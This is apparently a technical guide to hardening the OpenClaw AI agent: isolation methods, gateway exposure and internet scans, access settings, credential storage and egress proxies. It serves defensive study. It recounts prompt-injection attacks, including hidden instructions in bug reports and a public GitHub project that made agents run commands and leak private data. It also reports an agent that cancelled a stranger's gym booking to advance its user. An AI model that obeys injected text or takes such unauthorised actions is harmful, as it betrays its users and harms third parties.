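The simplest way to isolate an agent is to run it under a separate user account. The kernel then blocks it from opening files restricted to other accounts, such as the operator's private documents. This needs no extra software, but it fails if the agent's account can use administrator rights without a password.

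Operating-system rules can restrict a program more tightly than the user account it runs under does. On a Mac, Seatbelt limits a program to the files and connections permitted in a profile. Linux has several tools that developers often combine. Landlock lets a program permanently give up access to files, for itself and for any program it starts. Bubblewrap starts a program that can see only chosen folders, and seccomp blocks chosen system calls. Codex CLI's sandbox uses rules of this kind, so it can confine commands without a separate machine.

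A container combines similar restrictions into a package with its own files, process list and network. A program inside it sees what looks like a small computer, but the program's system calls still go to the host's kernel, so an attacker who finds a flaw in that kernel may be able to break out of the container.

gVisor adds a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself and passes relatively few to the host. A flaw in the host's kernel is then harder to reach from inside. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* describes how to run OpenClaw this way on Google's cloud. If no machine with gVisor is available, the agent waits indefinitely and does not start without it, which is the safer way to fail.

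A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel must still find a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that separates the virtual machine from the host. A separate physical computer has no hypervisor in common with the host, so the main routes to the operator's data are the network and any shared accounts.

| Isolation | What it still shares with the host | Main cost |
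|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | Kernel, network, installed programs and files open to all accounts | Moving or sharing the files the agent needs |
| Operating-system rules | Kernel, and any files and connections the rules permit | Programs that fail until the operator adjusts the rules |
| Container | Kernel, and any folders, devices or keys the operator passes in | Building images and supplying missing software |
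| gVisor | A small part of the kernel, the hardware and any mounted folders | Slower file and network work; no graphics processors in the Google setup |
| Virtual machine | Hardware, hypervisor and any shared folders | More memory, slower starts and a second operating system to update |
| Separate computer | Local network and connected accounts | Buying and maintaining the machine |

An operator can combine these methods, for example by running a container inside a virtual machine. The container limits ordinary mistakes to one folder, and the virtual machine protects the host if an attacker breaks out of the container.

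OpenClaw can also run commands on another computer over SSH, a standard protocol for remote logins. It copies the workspace there once and then works on the remote copy. The commands no longer run on the operator's machine, but the gateway stays where it was.

### Why a container alone may not be enough

The shared kernel is the best-known weakness of containers, but the way people configure them can be a more immediate one, as two security tests show. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes authorised attacks that IBM researchers carried out in 2025 on two proprietary agent products. The researchers wanted to know whether products with stricter development and review had fewer weaknesses than open-source agents.

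One product was an assistant that analyses GitHub bug reports and drafts fixes. The testers had its code and a diagram of its infrastructure, and they worked on a copy isolated from the live service. They considered attacks by project owners and by outsiders who could only read the code and submit bug reports. The other product was a platform on which customers build their own chatbot agents, and the attacker was an ordinary customer.

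The GitHub assistant could run only commands on a permitted list. Its developers had compiled the list from commands that agents often used in benchmark tests and banned some dangerous options. But a few of the permitted commands had lesser-known features that could start other programs. The testers hid instructions in a bug report and got the assistant to run commands of their choice.

The container around the assistant did not limit the damage because it could connect to outside servers and to internal cloud storage, where the testers found copies of other projects that used the assistant. Someone who could only submit a bug report to one project could therefore have reached other projects' data.

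The chatbot platform let customers run Python code by design, so the testers looked at what that code could reach. The container had unrestricted outbound connections and few limits on system calls. It contained security certificates and the addresses of internal services. Some data remained in storage between container sessions, which created a risk that one customer could read another's data. When the testers asked the model for code that would give them remote control, it identified the code as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it.

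The developers had relied on protections that did not fit agents. The GitHub assistant's team treated a user who tagged a bug report for review as having consented to everything the agent did. But the user could not see the hidden instructions, so that consent was meaningless. Existing monitoring also raised no alarm because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service.

Eykholt and colleagues recommend treating all code that an agent runs as untrusted. Specifically, they advise operators to:

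- run the agent under an account with few rights;
- combine containers with kernel-enforced limits such as seccomp or AppArmor, which restricts what a Linux program can access;
- permit outbound connections only to approved addresses;
- remove unneeded tools and secrets from container images.

The study tested only two products, too few to show how common these weaknesses are, and it gives no success rates. It does show that a container can fail to protect sensitive material even when no one breaks out of it. In both tests, the testers reached that material through access the container already had. A virtual machine with the same network access and stored secrets would have helped little. An operator should therefore limit both before adding stronger isolation.

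Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed OpenClaw's design, based on its code from February 2026. The review is weaker evidence because they did not attack OpenClaw in the same way. Their main concern was that an agent with an unsandboxed main session can change its own configuration and code. In theory, an injected instruction could make the agent turn off its own protections one by one.

As of October, the tool the agent uses to manage its gateway can no longer write configuration, according to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*. But a shell command on the host can still edit the configuration file if the agent's account owns it, so the concern remains for default installations. Running commands in a sandbox without access to the file would address this.

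Programs control Docker through a local connection called the Docker socket. OpenClaw warns that mounting this socket in a sandbox effectively gives the sandbox control of the host. If an operator runs the gateway in a container and also uses Docker for sandboxing, the gateway needs the host's socket to start the sandbox containers. If an attacker then takes over the gateway, its container offers the host little protection. Running the whole installation in a virtual machine would avoid exposing the operator's main system in this way.

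OpenClaw's sandbox also covers only part of the program. The gateway runs outside it, as do plugins, which run in the gateway process. The OpenClaw project describes the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary". The sandbox's restrictions also depend on the software working correctly, and in May 2026 the security company Cyera disclosed a group of OpenClaw flaws known as Claw Chain. Operators should update older installations before relying on any of these settings.

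### NemoClaw and OpenShell

NVIDIA offers a hardened way to run OpenClaw, called NemoClaw. A policy file lists what the agent may reach, and a separate program called OpenShell enforces it while the agent runs. If the agent tries to contact an unlisted address, OpenShell blocks the request and shows it to the operator. According to NVIDIA, the operator's approval lasts for the session, and a permanent change requires editing the policy file and repeating the setup.

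This corrects an important weakness of OpenClaw's defaults, because an injected command cannot contact an arbitrary server without the operator's approval. During setup, the operator chooses between restricted, balanced and open access, so she need not write a policy from scratch. Balanced is the default and permits several sources of software packages. Open adds services such as Slack and Outlook.

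The protection depends on what the list permits. NemoClaw's default list includes GitHub and Telegram, which both accept uploads, so a hijacked agent with a working login might send data there without triggering a prompt. An operator with confidential files should remove any service the task does not need. NemoClaw does not prevent prompt injection, because it mixes trusted and untrusted text in one context.

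OpenClaw users can adopt OpenShell without NemoClaw by selecting it as their sandbox. In the default "mirror" mode, OpenClaw copies the workspace into the sandbox before each command and copies the results back after it. A harmful file created in the sandbox can therefore end up on the host, where the operator may open it. The "remote" mode does not copy results back automatically, so the operator has to retrieve finished work manually.

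### How strong the isolation should be

How much isolation an agent needs depends on what could go wrong and what else is on the machine. A model that misreads a request is unlikely to exploit a kernel flaw as a result, so a separate account or a well-configured container will usually limit the damage to files the agent can access. On a spare computer with no valuable data or connected accounts, either may be enough.

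Prompt injection requires more caution because a hijacked agent can use the model's technical skill to attack the systems around it. In a December 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, current models broke into a simulated company network, though safeguards were off and the network had no active defenders.

The result makes it unsafe to assume that an attacker needs human experts to find a way out of an agent's environment. It does not measure how well a container or virtual machine would prevent an escape, because escaping either is a different task from breaking into a network. The safeguards on publicly available models may stop some attempts, but an operator cannot verify how reliably they would stop a new attack.

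An agent that reads text from strangers should be separated by more than a shared kernel from any patient records, client files or administrator logins on the host. A dedicated virtual machine or separate computer is a better choice, and the whole installation, including the gateway, should run on it. The operator should still sandbox commands within that machine, since it also holds the gateway's configuration and stored logins.

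## Who can reach and instruct the agent

A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do no matter who instructs it, and OpenClaw has separate settings for who may do so. People can reach the agent either through a chat app or through a network connection to the gateway, which has a browser-based control page. The gateway connection gives them more power, because anyone who gains access to it can also change settings and approve actions.

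*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) categorises the weaknesses described in OpenClaw security reports. Access failures are the largest category, at 35.3 per cent, and include agents that exceed their permissions as well as exposed gateways and weak authentication.

### Network connections to the gateway

OpenClaw's gateway listens for network connections on port 18789 by default, and the `gateway.bind` setting determines which address it listens on. An ordinary installation uses "loopback", which accepts connections only from the same machine. With "lan", the gateway listens on 0.0.0.0, which means every network the machine belongs to. On a home laptop that is usually the household's network, but on a rented server with a public address it may be the whole internet.

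According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure* (October 2026), the gateway listens on 0.0.0.0 by default when it runs in a container, so that traffic from outside the container can reach it. Other containers on the same network can then connect, and outsiders usually can too if the operator publishes the port (opens it on the host). Docker routes traffic for published ports around some of the host's usual firewall rules, so a port may stay exposed even after the operator blocks it in the firewall.

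The gateway will not start without authentication if it listens on any address other than loopback. Most operators use a token, a secret string that works like a password. The setup program creates one even for loopback installations, but the operator can replace it with a weak one. In February 2026, Cruz showed in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* that the gateway accepted the single letter "a". By October it rejected blank tokens and published placeholders, but a token of fewer than 24 characters only produced a warning in the security audit.

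Anyone with the token can use the gateway's programming interface with full operator rights, even if they request fewer. An operator therefore cannot use the token to give a colleague limited access. For browser access, the operator must normally also approve each new device that connects from another machine.

OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* advises operators who need remote access to choose the narrowest method that works. Its first choice is to keep the gateway on loopback and connect through an SSH tunnel, which encrypts traffic to the machine. The second is Tailscale, a private network that only enrolled devices can join. Listening on a local network ranks below both and requires authentication, a firewall that admits only known devices, and no open route from the internet.

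A loopback address does not stop attacks through the operator's browser, which runs on the same machine. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation, describes a flaw that let an attacker run code through OpenClaw after one click on a link to a malicious page. The attack stole the gateway's token, according to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), a community review of an exposure report, and version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw.

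### When outside traffic looks local

A reverse proxy forwards requests from the internet to another program. Some operators put one in front of a loopback gateway so that they can open the control page from anywhere. If the proxy runs on the same machine as the gateway, every request it forwards appears to come from a local address. A gateway that skips authentication for local connections will then accept requests without authentication from anyone on the internet who can reach the proxy. Cruz described this setup as one of the two most common workarounds among people who wanted remote access, and warned that it could leave an agent completely open.

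The same mistake can affect chat messages. A GitLab advisory describes a flaw in OpenClaw's connector for BlueBubbles, which links OpenClaw to Apple's iMessage. The connector treated any request from a loopback address as authenticated. When the connector ran behind a proxy, an outsider could insert messages without the operator's password.

Proxies usually add a line to each request, called a header, that gives the original sender's address. As of October, a gateway with a token or password rejects requests from a proxy on its own machine unless the operator has listed that proxy as trusted. The operator must also make the proxy overwrite this header, because if the proxy only adds to it, a false address written by the sender stays in place.

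NVIDIA's NemoClaw, the hardened way to run OpenClaw, had a different problem with its network defaults. It can use Ollama, which runs language models on the user's own computer and whose API has no authentication. ClawBeat's *Finding Nemo(Claw)* (2026), a summary of a Dark Reading story, reports that NemoClaw set Ollama to listen on all network interfaces instead of loopback, which also disabled a check that normally stops web pages from contacting Ollama. A malicious page could therefore add hidden instructions to every conversation by altering the template that turns OpenClaw's messages into model input.

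Version 0.0.35 fixed the flaw on macOS and Linux, but Windows had no fix when the summary appeared on 25 August. OpenClaw's gateway refuses to start on such an address without authentication, but that rule does not cover other programs. An operator should therefore scan the machine from outside and account for every port that responds.

### What the internet scans counted

A gateway is reachable if it responds to a connection from the internet. It is unauthenticated if it gives access without a token or password. It is exploitable if an attacker can take control of it through missing authentication or a software flaw. The published totals count reachable gateways, although news coverage often treats them as exploitable.

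Three security companies ran the main scans for exposed OpenClaw deployments in early 2026. Censys published its results in *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Cruz reported Bitsight's, and SecurityScorecard described its own in *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*. Constantinescu (2026) reported in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* that SecurityScorecard's total rose within days. CyberDesserts (2026) searched Censys's data again at the end of March in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*.

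| Date in 2026 | Scan | Method | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Search for the control page's title under its two earlier names | 21,639 instances |
| 27 January–8 February | Bitsight (Cruz) | Daily probe of port 18789 | More than 30,000 distinct instances |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | Page icons, security certificates and domain names | 40,214 instances at 28,663 internet addresses |
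| 12 February | SecurityScorecard (Constantinescu) | Later total from its continuing scan | More than 135,000 instances |
| 31 March | Censys data (CyberDesserts) | Software fingerprint on four ports | 63,070 instances |

Timing explains part of the difference, since Censys saw the number of instances grow from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. The scans also counted different things. Bitsight counted every instance it saw on any day, including those that had since gone offline. SecurityScorecard found more instances than addresses because one address can host several. Censys searched in January for pages titled "Moltbot" or "clawdbot", so it would have missed any that already had the OpenClaw name.

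CyberDesserts compares SecurityScorecard's February count of 135,000 with Censys's March count of 63,070 and concludes that exposure fell by about 53 per cent. Some of that fall is probably real, but the Censys search covered only four ports, whereas SecurityScorecard's method did not depend on the port. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies AI agents, cites more than 500,000 internet-facing instances for late March, about eight times the Censys count. It takes that figure from other sources and does not explain the counting method. The Censys figure is better supported because CyberDesserts published the search that produced it.

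None of these totals shows how many gateways lacked authentication. Censys reported that most of the instances it saw still required a token. But versions that predate the OpenClaw name could run without authentication, and Cruz found that people were still installing them in early February. About 78 per cent of the instances in SecurityScorecard's first count had one of the older names.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports SecurityScorecard's finding that an attacker could run code on 12,812 of 40,214 instances, or 32 per cent. SecurityScorecard's own post says 35.4 per cent, probably from a later count. Penligent's *The headline is about infrastructure, not autonomy* gives 15,200 vulnerable addresses for such a count, which would be 35.4 per cent of about 42,900. The scanners probably inferred the flaws from software versions, since breaking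 into thousands of strangers' machines would be illegal. Before the report came out, OpenClaw had fixed the flaws that SecurityScorecard named, so updating would have removed them.

Authentication does not make a gateway safe to expose. Zero Day Initiative's *OpenClaw Canvas Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw, since fixed, that let remote attackers bypass authentication on part of the gateway. Attackers also search for exposed gateways. Cruz quotes researchers whose decoy on port 18789 received its first probes within minutes. The more skilled attackers ignored the model and sent commands directly to the gateway.

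Bitsight traced some exposed instances to organisations in health care, finance and government. SecurityScorecard had blamed the exposure on a default that listens on all interfaces, but the community review points out that this default applied to the Docker configuration, not to ordinary installations. Many of the exposed gateways were therefore probably in containers or on servers where someone had changed the listening address. The scans cannot detect gateways on loopback, so they cannot measure what share of all installations is exposed.

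### Who can send the agent a message

The second route does not require any open port. The agent logs in to a chat service, and anyone who can message that account can try to instruct it. OpenClaw has four modes for direct messages:

- **Pairing**, the usual default, holds back unknown senders until the operator approves their code, which expires after an hour.
- **Allowlist** blocks everyone who is not on a list, without offering a code.
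- **Open** admits anyone. The operator has to add an asterisk to the list of permitted senders, so this mode is hard to turn on by accident.
- **Disabled** ignores all direct messages.

Pairing suits a personal assistant that new contacts may need to reach. An allowlist is safer when the operator knows all the users in advance, because nobody can approve a stranger's request by mistake. In both modes, the operator should leave off the settings that identify people by name instead of by a fixed account number, since anyone may be able to take a permitted user's name. OpenClaw marks these settings as dangerous.

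In a group chat, OpenClaw first checks whether the group is permitted and whether the sender may trigger the agent there. It then checks whether the message mentions the agent or replies to it. Requiring a mention keeps the agent from responding to every message, but it does not control access, because any member can type one. The operator has to list the permitted senders separately to limit use to some members.

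These checks apply to the person who triggers the agent, not to all the text that comes with the message. By default, when a permitted user replies to a stranger's message, the model receives the stranger's words as quoted text. Setting `contextVisibility` to "allowlist" removes quoted text and chat history written by anyone who is not a permitted sender. It does not filter the web pages and documents the agent reads, which can also contain hidden instructions.

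Several people may also share one conversation without realising it. OpenClaw's default configuration puts all direct messages into a single session so that one person can continue a conversation from another device. The United Nations University's *From Laptop to Organization* warns that this can make one user's history and files visible to another. OpenClaw's local setup program avoids this by giving each sender a separate session, unless the operator has already chosen otherwise. An operator who writes the configuration by hand has to set `session.dmScope` to "per-channel-peer" to get the same separation.

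### A team channel with one agent

Suppose a small company adds an OpenClaw agent to a Slack channel. The office manager has given the agent access to the accounts mailbox and a folder of payroll files so it can help her with invoices. A contractor in the channel mentions the agent and asks it what everyone earns.

The channel is on the permitted list, the contractor is a permitted sender, and his message mentions the agent, so every check passes. If the model requests the payroll file, the operating system opens it because the agent's account has permission to read it. The answer then appears in the channel, where everyone can see it. The contractor's own login could not have opened the file, but the system never checked it.

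Anyone admitted to the channel can use the agent's permissions in this way. OpenClaw reserves a few tools for the owner, including those for scheduling tasks and configuring the gateway, but other users can have the agent use the rest. Giving each person a separate session would keep the manager's earlier messages out of the contractor's conversation, but it would not protect the payroll folder, because both sessions use the same files and logins.

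The company could instead give the channel its own agent, with no access to payroll or the accounts mailbox. OpenClaw's guidance allows a shared company agent if its users trust one another and use it only for business. The agent should run on a dedicated machine or in a dedicated container, with its own accounts. If the contractor is not one of those trusted users, he needs an agent on a separate gateway.

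### Why people who distrust each other need separate gateways

OpenClaw follows a single-trusted-user model, trusting each authenticated operator with the whole gateway, so operators have no private areas within it. The gateway uses a session's label to route messages, not to authorize the sender to read that session. Anyone who can edit the configuration file can also remove its restrictions. OpenClaw therefore recommends separate gateways and logins for people who may act against each other, preferably under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

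Version 2.0 made sharing easier but did not remove this limit. According to OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode* (December 2026), colleagues can see who started a session, take responsibility for it and invite others by mentioning them. An operator can define roles that restrict who may view or write in other people's sessions, and removing someone from a session stops the work they started there. OpenClaw still describes a shared gateway as "one trust domain for sessions, tools, credentials, and files".

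A hostile colleague who can still use an agent with broad tools may therefore reach the same data another way. Administrators can also see other people's drafts and manage their scheduled jobs.

Shared sessions also create a new way for information to leave the team. A session's creator or an administrator can make it public, which lets anyone with the link read the conversation without signing in. Readers can also see messages added later, shared images and summaries of the agent's tool use, but not the full tool results. Turning off public access stops further reading but doesn't remove copies people have already made. A team that handles client or patient data should treat publishing a session as a disclosure and decide in advance who may do it.

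### Access settings in the hardened baseline

The hardened baseline described earlier also uses gateway, session and channel settings to restrict who can reach the agent, as documented in July 2026.

| Setting | Hardened baseline | Effect | What the operator still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gateway.bind` | "loopback" | Only programs on the same machine can connect | Check any proxy or container that forwards traffic |
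| `gateway.auth` | Token | Connections need a secret | Replace the sample token with a long random one |
| `session.dmScope` | "per-channel-peer" | Each sender has a separate conversation | Separate the files and logins too, if users need privacy |
| WhatsApp `dmPolicy` | "pairing" | Unknown senders wait for approval | Approve only people who may use all the agent's tools |
| WhatsApp `groups` | All groups, with a mention required | The agent stays silent unless someone mentions it | Replace the asterisk with named groups |

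The last setting is looser than "hardened" suggests, because its asterisk permits every group the WhatsApp account belongs to. If someone adds the account to a new group, that group passes the first check. The baseline's channel settings also cover only WhatsApp, so an operator who connects Slack or Telegram has to set the rules for each, starting from that channel's defaults.

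## Credentials, data and outbound connections

Anyone who can get an instruction to an agent, whether through a chat channel or a hidden line in a document, can try to make it send out the data it can read, including keys to other systems. A thief can use a stolen key from their own computer, where the operator's sandbox and approval settings don't apply, until someone revokes it.

### What an agent can take with it

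Passwords and API keys are the obvious targets for thieves, but login tokens are just as useful because they let a program into an account without the password. Browser sessions work similarly. When a user signs in to a website, the browser stores a small file as proof, so an agent that controls the browser can act as that user without seeing the password.

OpenClaw's transcripts are another target because they can include file contents, command output and secrets that someone pasted into a chat. The contents of a confidential file may therefore remain in a transcript after the user deletes the original. Other agents on the same gateway may be able to read these transcripts, so OpenClaw's *Release notes* advise operators to review that access before upgrading.

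Secrets also end up in files that people may not think to protect. *SecBlog Weekly 011* (Reed, 2026) describes a search of public GitHub projects by the security company Apiiro. When a Claude Code user approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, the program saves the whole command, including any password, in a settings file. Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file, and 1,122 of them contained what it judged to be real secrets. Older versions of the files, shared settings and saved transcripts brought the total to 2,539 secrets. Apiiro did not test whether they still worked, though one organisation confirmed that its key did.

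Some data leaves during normal use. Most agents use a model hosted by another company, and the harness sends that company the context at every step. As IMDA points out, the context can include files and emails that the user did not realise the agent would open. If the agent reads a settings file with a key in it, the provider receives the key too. A list of permitted destinations cannot prevent this, because it must include the provider for the agent to work.

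An operator can avoid sending this data out by running a model locally, but models that fit on an ordinary computer are usually weaker and easier to hijack. With a hosted model, the main protection is to keep sensitive files where the agent can't read them. Some regulated organisations also need a suitable contract with the provider.

### Where OpenClaw stores secrets and transcripts

OpenClaw keeps most of its data in a hidden folder, `~/.openclaw`, in the home folder of the account that runs it. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises operators to assume that anything in this folder may be private.

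| Location inside `~/.openclaw` | Contents |
|---|---|
| `openclaw.json` | Settings, which may include the gateway token |
| `credentials/` | Chat logins, such as WhatsApp's, and lists of approved senders |
| `state/openclaw.sqlite` | The shared secret store and login tokens for MCP servers |
| `agents/<agentId>/agent/openclaw-agent.sqlite` | Logins for model providers, sessions and transcripts |
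| `agents/<agentId>/sessions/` | Older transcripts and archives |
| `sandboxes/` | Sandbox workspaces, including copies of files that commands read or wrote |

Version 2.0 moved transcripts from separate files into the database, but the archives can still hold private messages, so an operator who wants to delete old conversations has to check both the database and the archives. OpenClaw automatically removes recognisable secrets from logs and transcripts, and operators can add their own patterns, but a password that matches no pattern will remain.

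As of September 2026, OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* describes the secrets in version 2.0 as stored unencrypted in a database file that only the account that owns it can access. Before 2.0, OpenClaw kept tokens and keys in unencrypted JSON files, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The new store gives better control over who sees a secret through OpenClaw, but someone who copies the database file can still read everything in it.

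Encryption would help if a thief took the disk or a backup, which is why OpenClaw recommends encrypting the whole disk. It would do less against a hijacked agent, because the gateway has to decrypt a key to use it. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* argues that the remedy is delegated access, which gives the agent limited rights instead of the user's keys. Auth0 sells identity services, so it has an interest in that answer, but the point about encryption is sound. OpenClaw directs operators who need stronger storage to an outside vault, such as 1Password or HashiCorp Vault.

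OpenClaw's credential store has two kinds of entry. OpenClaw never displays a "protected secret" after the operator saves it. It passes an "agent-readable environment" value to host commands as plain text, so if an operator saves a bank key this way, the agent can print it or send it elsewhere.

Moving keys into the store is also optional. OpenClaw still accepts keys written directly into its settings, and the operator has to replace each one with a reference to the store or a vault. Copies left in old files stay readable, and the command `openclaw secrets audit --check` looks for them.

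Programs that the gateway starts can also inherit its secrets. Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026) list a fix in the November version, 2026.11.3, for two kinds of helper program that received gateway secrets they did not need.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a reported attack on an agent connected to GitHub. Someone put a malicious instruction in a public project. The agent read it, opened its user's private projects and published their contents.

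The attack required private data to steal, untrusted text to carry the instruction, and a channel through which the data could leave. Security researchers call this combination the "lethal trifecta". Each part is harmless enough alone, and the user might have wanted each of the agent's actions at another time, so a check that examines actions one at a time can miss the attack.

Meta turned this idea into a test in 2025, the Agents Rule of Two. An agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

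- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access sensitive data or systems.
- It can communicate with the outside or change something.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent should not run without human supervision. The third property is broader than the trifecta's outbound channel because it also covers harm that needs no outbound connection, such as deleting records.

Suppose a company's agent reads supplier invoices from the accounts mailbox, enters them in the accounting system and emails suppliers when a detail is missing. This agent fails the test because anyone can send it an invoice, the mailbox holds confidential correspondence, and the agent can both send email and change records. A forged invoice could carry a hidden instruction to forward the past year's bank statements to a new address.

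| Version of the agent | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Outside contact or changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the accounts mailbox, enters invoices and emails suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fails |
| Reads the accounts mailbox and drafts entries for a clerk | Yes | Yes | No | Passes |
| Reads a mailbox used only for new invoices and sends receipts | Yes | No, if the invoices are not confidential | Yes | Passes on that condition |
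| Enters figures that a clerk has checked | No | Yes | Yes | Passes |

The drafting agent is probably the best choice for most companies, but it passes only if it has no web access, because even a request to view a web page can carry stolen data in the URL. Invoices from known suppliers are still untrusted input, since an attacker may have taken over a supplier's mailbox.

The company could also use two agents, one to read the invoices and another to enter them. Parkinson and colleagues warn that a new session doesn't help if it takes in the same untrusted text and private data. The reading agent should pass on only a few fixed fields, such as the amount and the invoice number, and the company should take the supplier's bank details from its own records.

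An agent that satisfies the rule can still cause harm. The clerk may approve a draft with a false amount, and the agent that enters the data may put a correct figure in the wrong account. The rule limits what an attacker can achieve through prompt injection but does little to prevent ordinary mistakes.

### Building the hardened design

The invoice agent should have its own mail login and its own account in the accounting system. IMDA, whose advice draws on experience at Microsoft, Grab and Tencent, among others, calls managed identities a "foundational control layer" for agents. With separate accounts, the company can tell from its logs whether the agent or the clerk acted, and if something goes wrong, it can disable the agent's accounts without locking out the clerk. The agent also needs its own browser profile so that it cannot use the clerk's saved logins. Its permissions need limits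 too, because a separate identity with the clerk's full rights would gain the company little.

**Narrow, short-lived tokens.** Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant summarising the open issues in one GitHub project, which takes two read-only tools. An older type of GitHub token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can access. A newer type can limit it to reading one project, which would have prevented the attack described earlier.

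Broad access is also common outside AI agents. One study found excessive permissions in 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. If a token expires quickly, a thief has less time to use it, but copying a mailbox may take only minutes. IMDA recommends replacing credentials regularly, and immediately if the agent behaves strangely or the operator discovers a malicious skill.

An **outbound proxy** is a program that forwards the agent's requests to the internet and can refuse any destination not on the operator's list. IMDA prefers this to a simple firewall list because a proxy can also limit the rate of requests, inspect them and record them. OpenClaw can send its traffic through such a proxy, but the operator has to supply and run it.

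OpenClaw also has a built-in proxy, off by default and intended mainly to protect secrets. Its `allowedHosts` setting restricts where host commands can connect. If the operator omits it, commands can connect anywhere. An empty list blocks all hosts except those the operator has approved for a particular secret or exempted from inspection.

A command can ignore the built-in proxy and open a direct connection. The operator should therefore block direct connections with a firewall and let traffic out only through a proxy on another machine. This also meets IMDA's condition that the agent must not be able to change the controls that contain it. The built-in proxy can forward its traffic to the outer one, so an operator can use both.

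With **credential injection**, the agent puts a placeholder in its request, and the proxy replaces it with the real key before sending the request out. The agent never holds the key, so it can't leak it if hijacked.

### One request, step by step

The October version of OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* includes an example of an agent requesting a list of models from OpenAI.

1. The operator saves the OpenAI key as a protected secret and permits its use only with `api.openai.com`. She then turns on the built-in proxy and restarts the gateway.
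2. The model requests a shell command that contacts OpenAI. Where the key should go, the command has the name of a variable, `$OPENAI_API_KEY`.
3. After any approval check, the gateway starts the command and sets that variable to an encrypted placeholder. It also gives the command the proxy's address, a random password for the proxy, and a certificate that makes the command trust it.
4. The command sends its request to the proxy. If the password is wrong, the proxy rejects the request.
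5. The proxy decrypts the request and finds the placeholder. It checks that the gateway issued this placeholder to this command, and that the destination exactly matches the permitted host.
6. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request to OpenAI over an encrypted connection.
7. OpenAI's reply goes back to the agent. When the command ends, the gateway cancels its access to the proxy.

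If the agent follows an injected instruction to send the same key to an attacker's server, the proxy blocks the request because the host does not match. If the command bypasses the proxy, the attacker receives only the placeholder, which is useless without the gateway.

OpenClaw's version has a serious gap because the automatic swap works only for commands that run on the gateway's host. Sandboxed commands receive no placeholders. Host commands normally run under the same account as the gateway, so they can also open the unencrypted database where the real key is stored. OpenClaw's *Secrets* acknowledges that hiding a key from the settings does not stop a host agent from reading files, and relies on the sandbox to prevent this. An operator who uses only these built-in features must choose between the automatic swap on the host and file isolation in the sandbox.

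When the proxy blocks a request, its error message includes the command that would allow the requested host. An operator should test whether the agent can run that command itself.

Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, combines the two protections. According to Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)*, the proxy runs on the host, while the agent's tools run in a Docker container that holds placeholders instead of real credentials. This arrangement is better for an agent that handles valuable keys, provided that the container cannot read the host's files. The proxy is optional and does not yet work with Hermes's other ways of running commands.

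### What still gets through

Credential injection protects the key but not the account behind it. If the invoice agent is allowed to send email, a hijacked agent can send a fraudulent message, and the proxy will add the correct credential, so the mail service receives a valid request. Only narrower permissions at that service, or a person who checks the message, can stop this.

A permitted service may have weak controls of its own. In August 2026, Willison quoted an OpenClaw agent that had found a flaw in an Australian gym's booking system, which let anyone cancel other people's reservations. The agent "tested" the flaw by cancelling the place of the person at the top of a waiting list, which moved its user up one place. It needed no stolen password. A list of permitted destinations would not have prevented the cancellation, because the agent had a reason to contact the site.

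Data can still leave through permitted services that accept uploads, such as GitHub, even if the agent has no login there. An injected instruction can include the attacker's GitHub login, in which case the proxy detects a permitted destination and no secret to protect.

The key can still leak if a permitted service repeats it in a reply, such as an error message. OpenClaw's proxy also checks a destination's name but not its IP address, so an attacker who tampers with DNS could redirect the request.

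### Should permissions change during a task?

The invoice agent does much the same work every day, so the company can give it a fixed set of permissions. It is harder to choose a fixed set for a general coding assistant, which may need to read one project, change another and contact a new service on the same day. A set large enough for all of this gives the assistant more access than each task needs, while a smaller set leads to constant requests for more.

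Models do not reliably choose the least powerful tool that will do the job. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30 per cent of the time. They propose "elastic least privilege", which makes extra access temporary and gives the model an incentive to avoid it.

The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more, up to a limit that its owner sets. Each loan expires after a set time. Extra access uses up a budget that refills slowly, and the model can see the price before it chooses an action. The price per minute is:

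cost = *s* × the sum of (*h* × *w*) over all borrowed permissions

Here *w* is the power of a permission. Reading might count as 1, writing as 3 and administration as 9. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier *s* equals 1 / (1 − *n*/3), where *n* is how many of the three Rule of Two properties the session has, so it is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two. The system refuses any request that would add the third, whatever the budget. A property stays with the session after the permission expires, because private text that the model has read remains in its context.

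In the paper's worked example, an agent repairs a public project. It already reads messages from strangers, so *s* is 1.5 and reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to a public project adds the outside channel, which raises *s* to 3. Reading and writing together then use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, so borrowing both for 20 minutes would use 240 units. An agent that reads for six minutes, adds write access for the next six and then gives both back uses 93 units, including a small addition for the second request.

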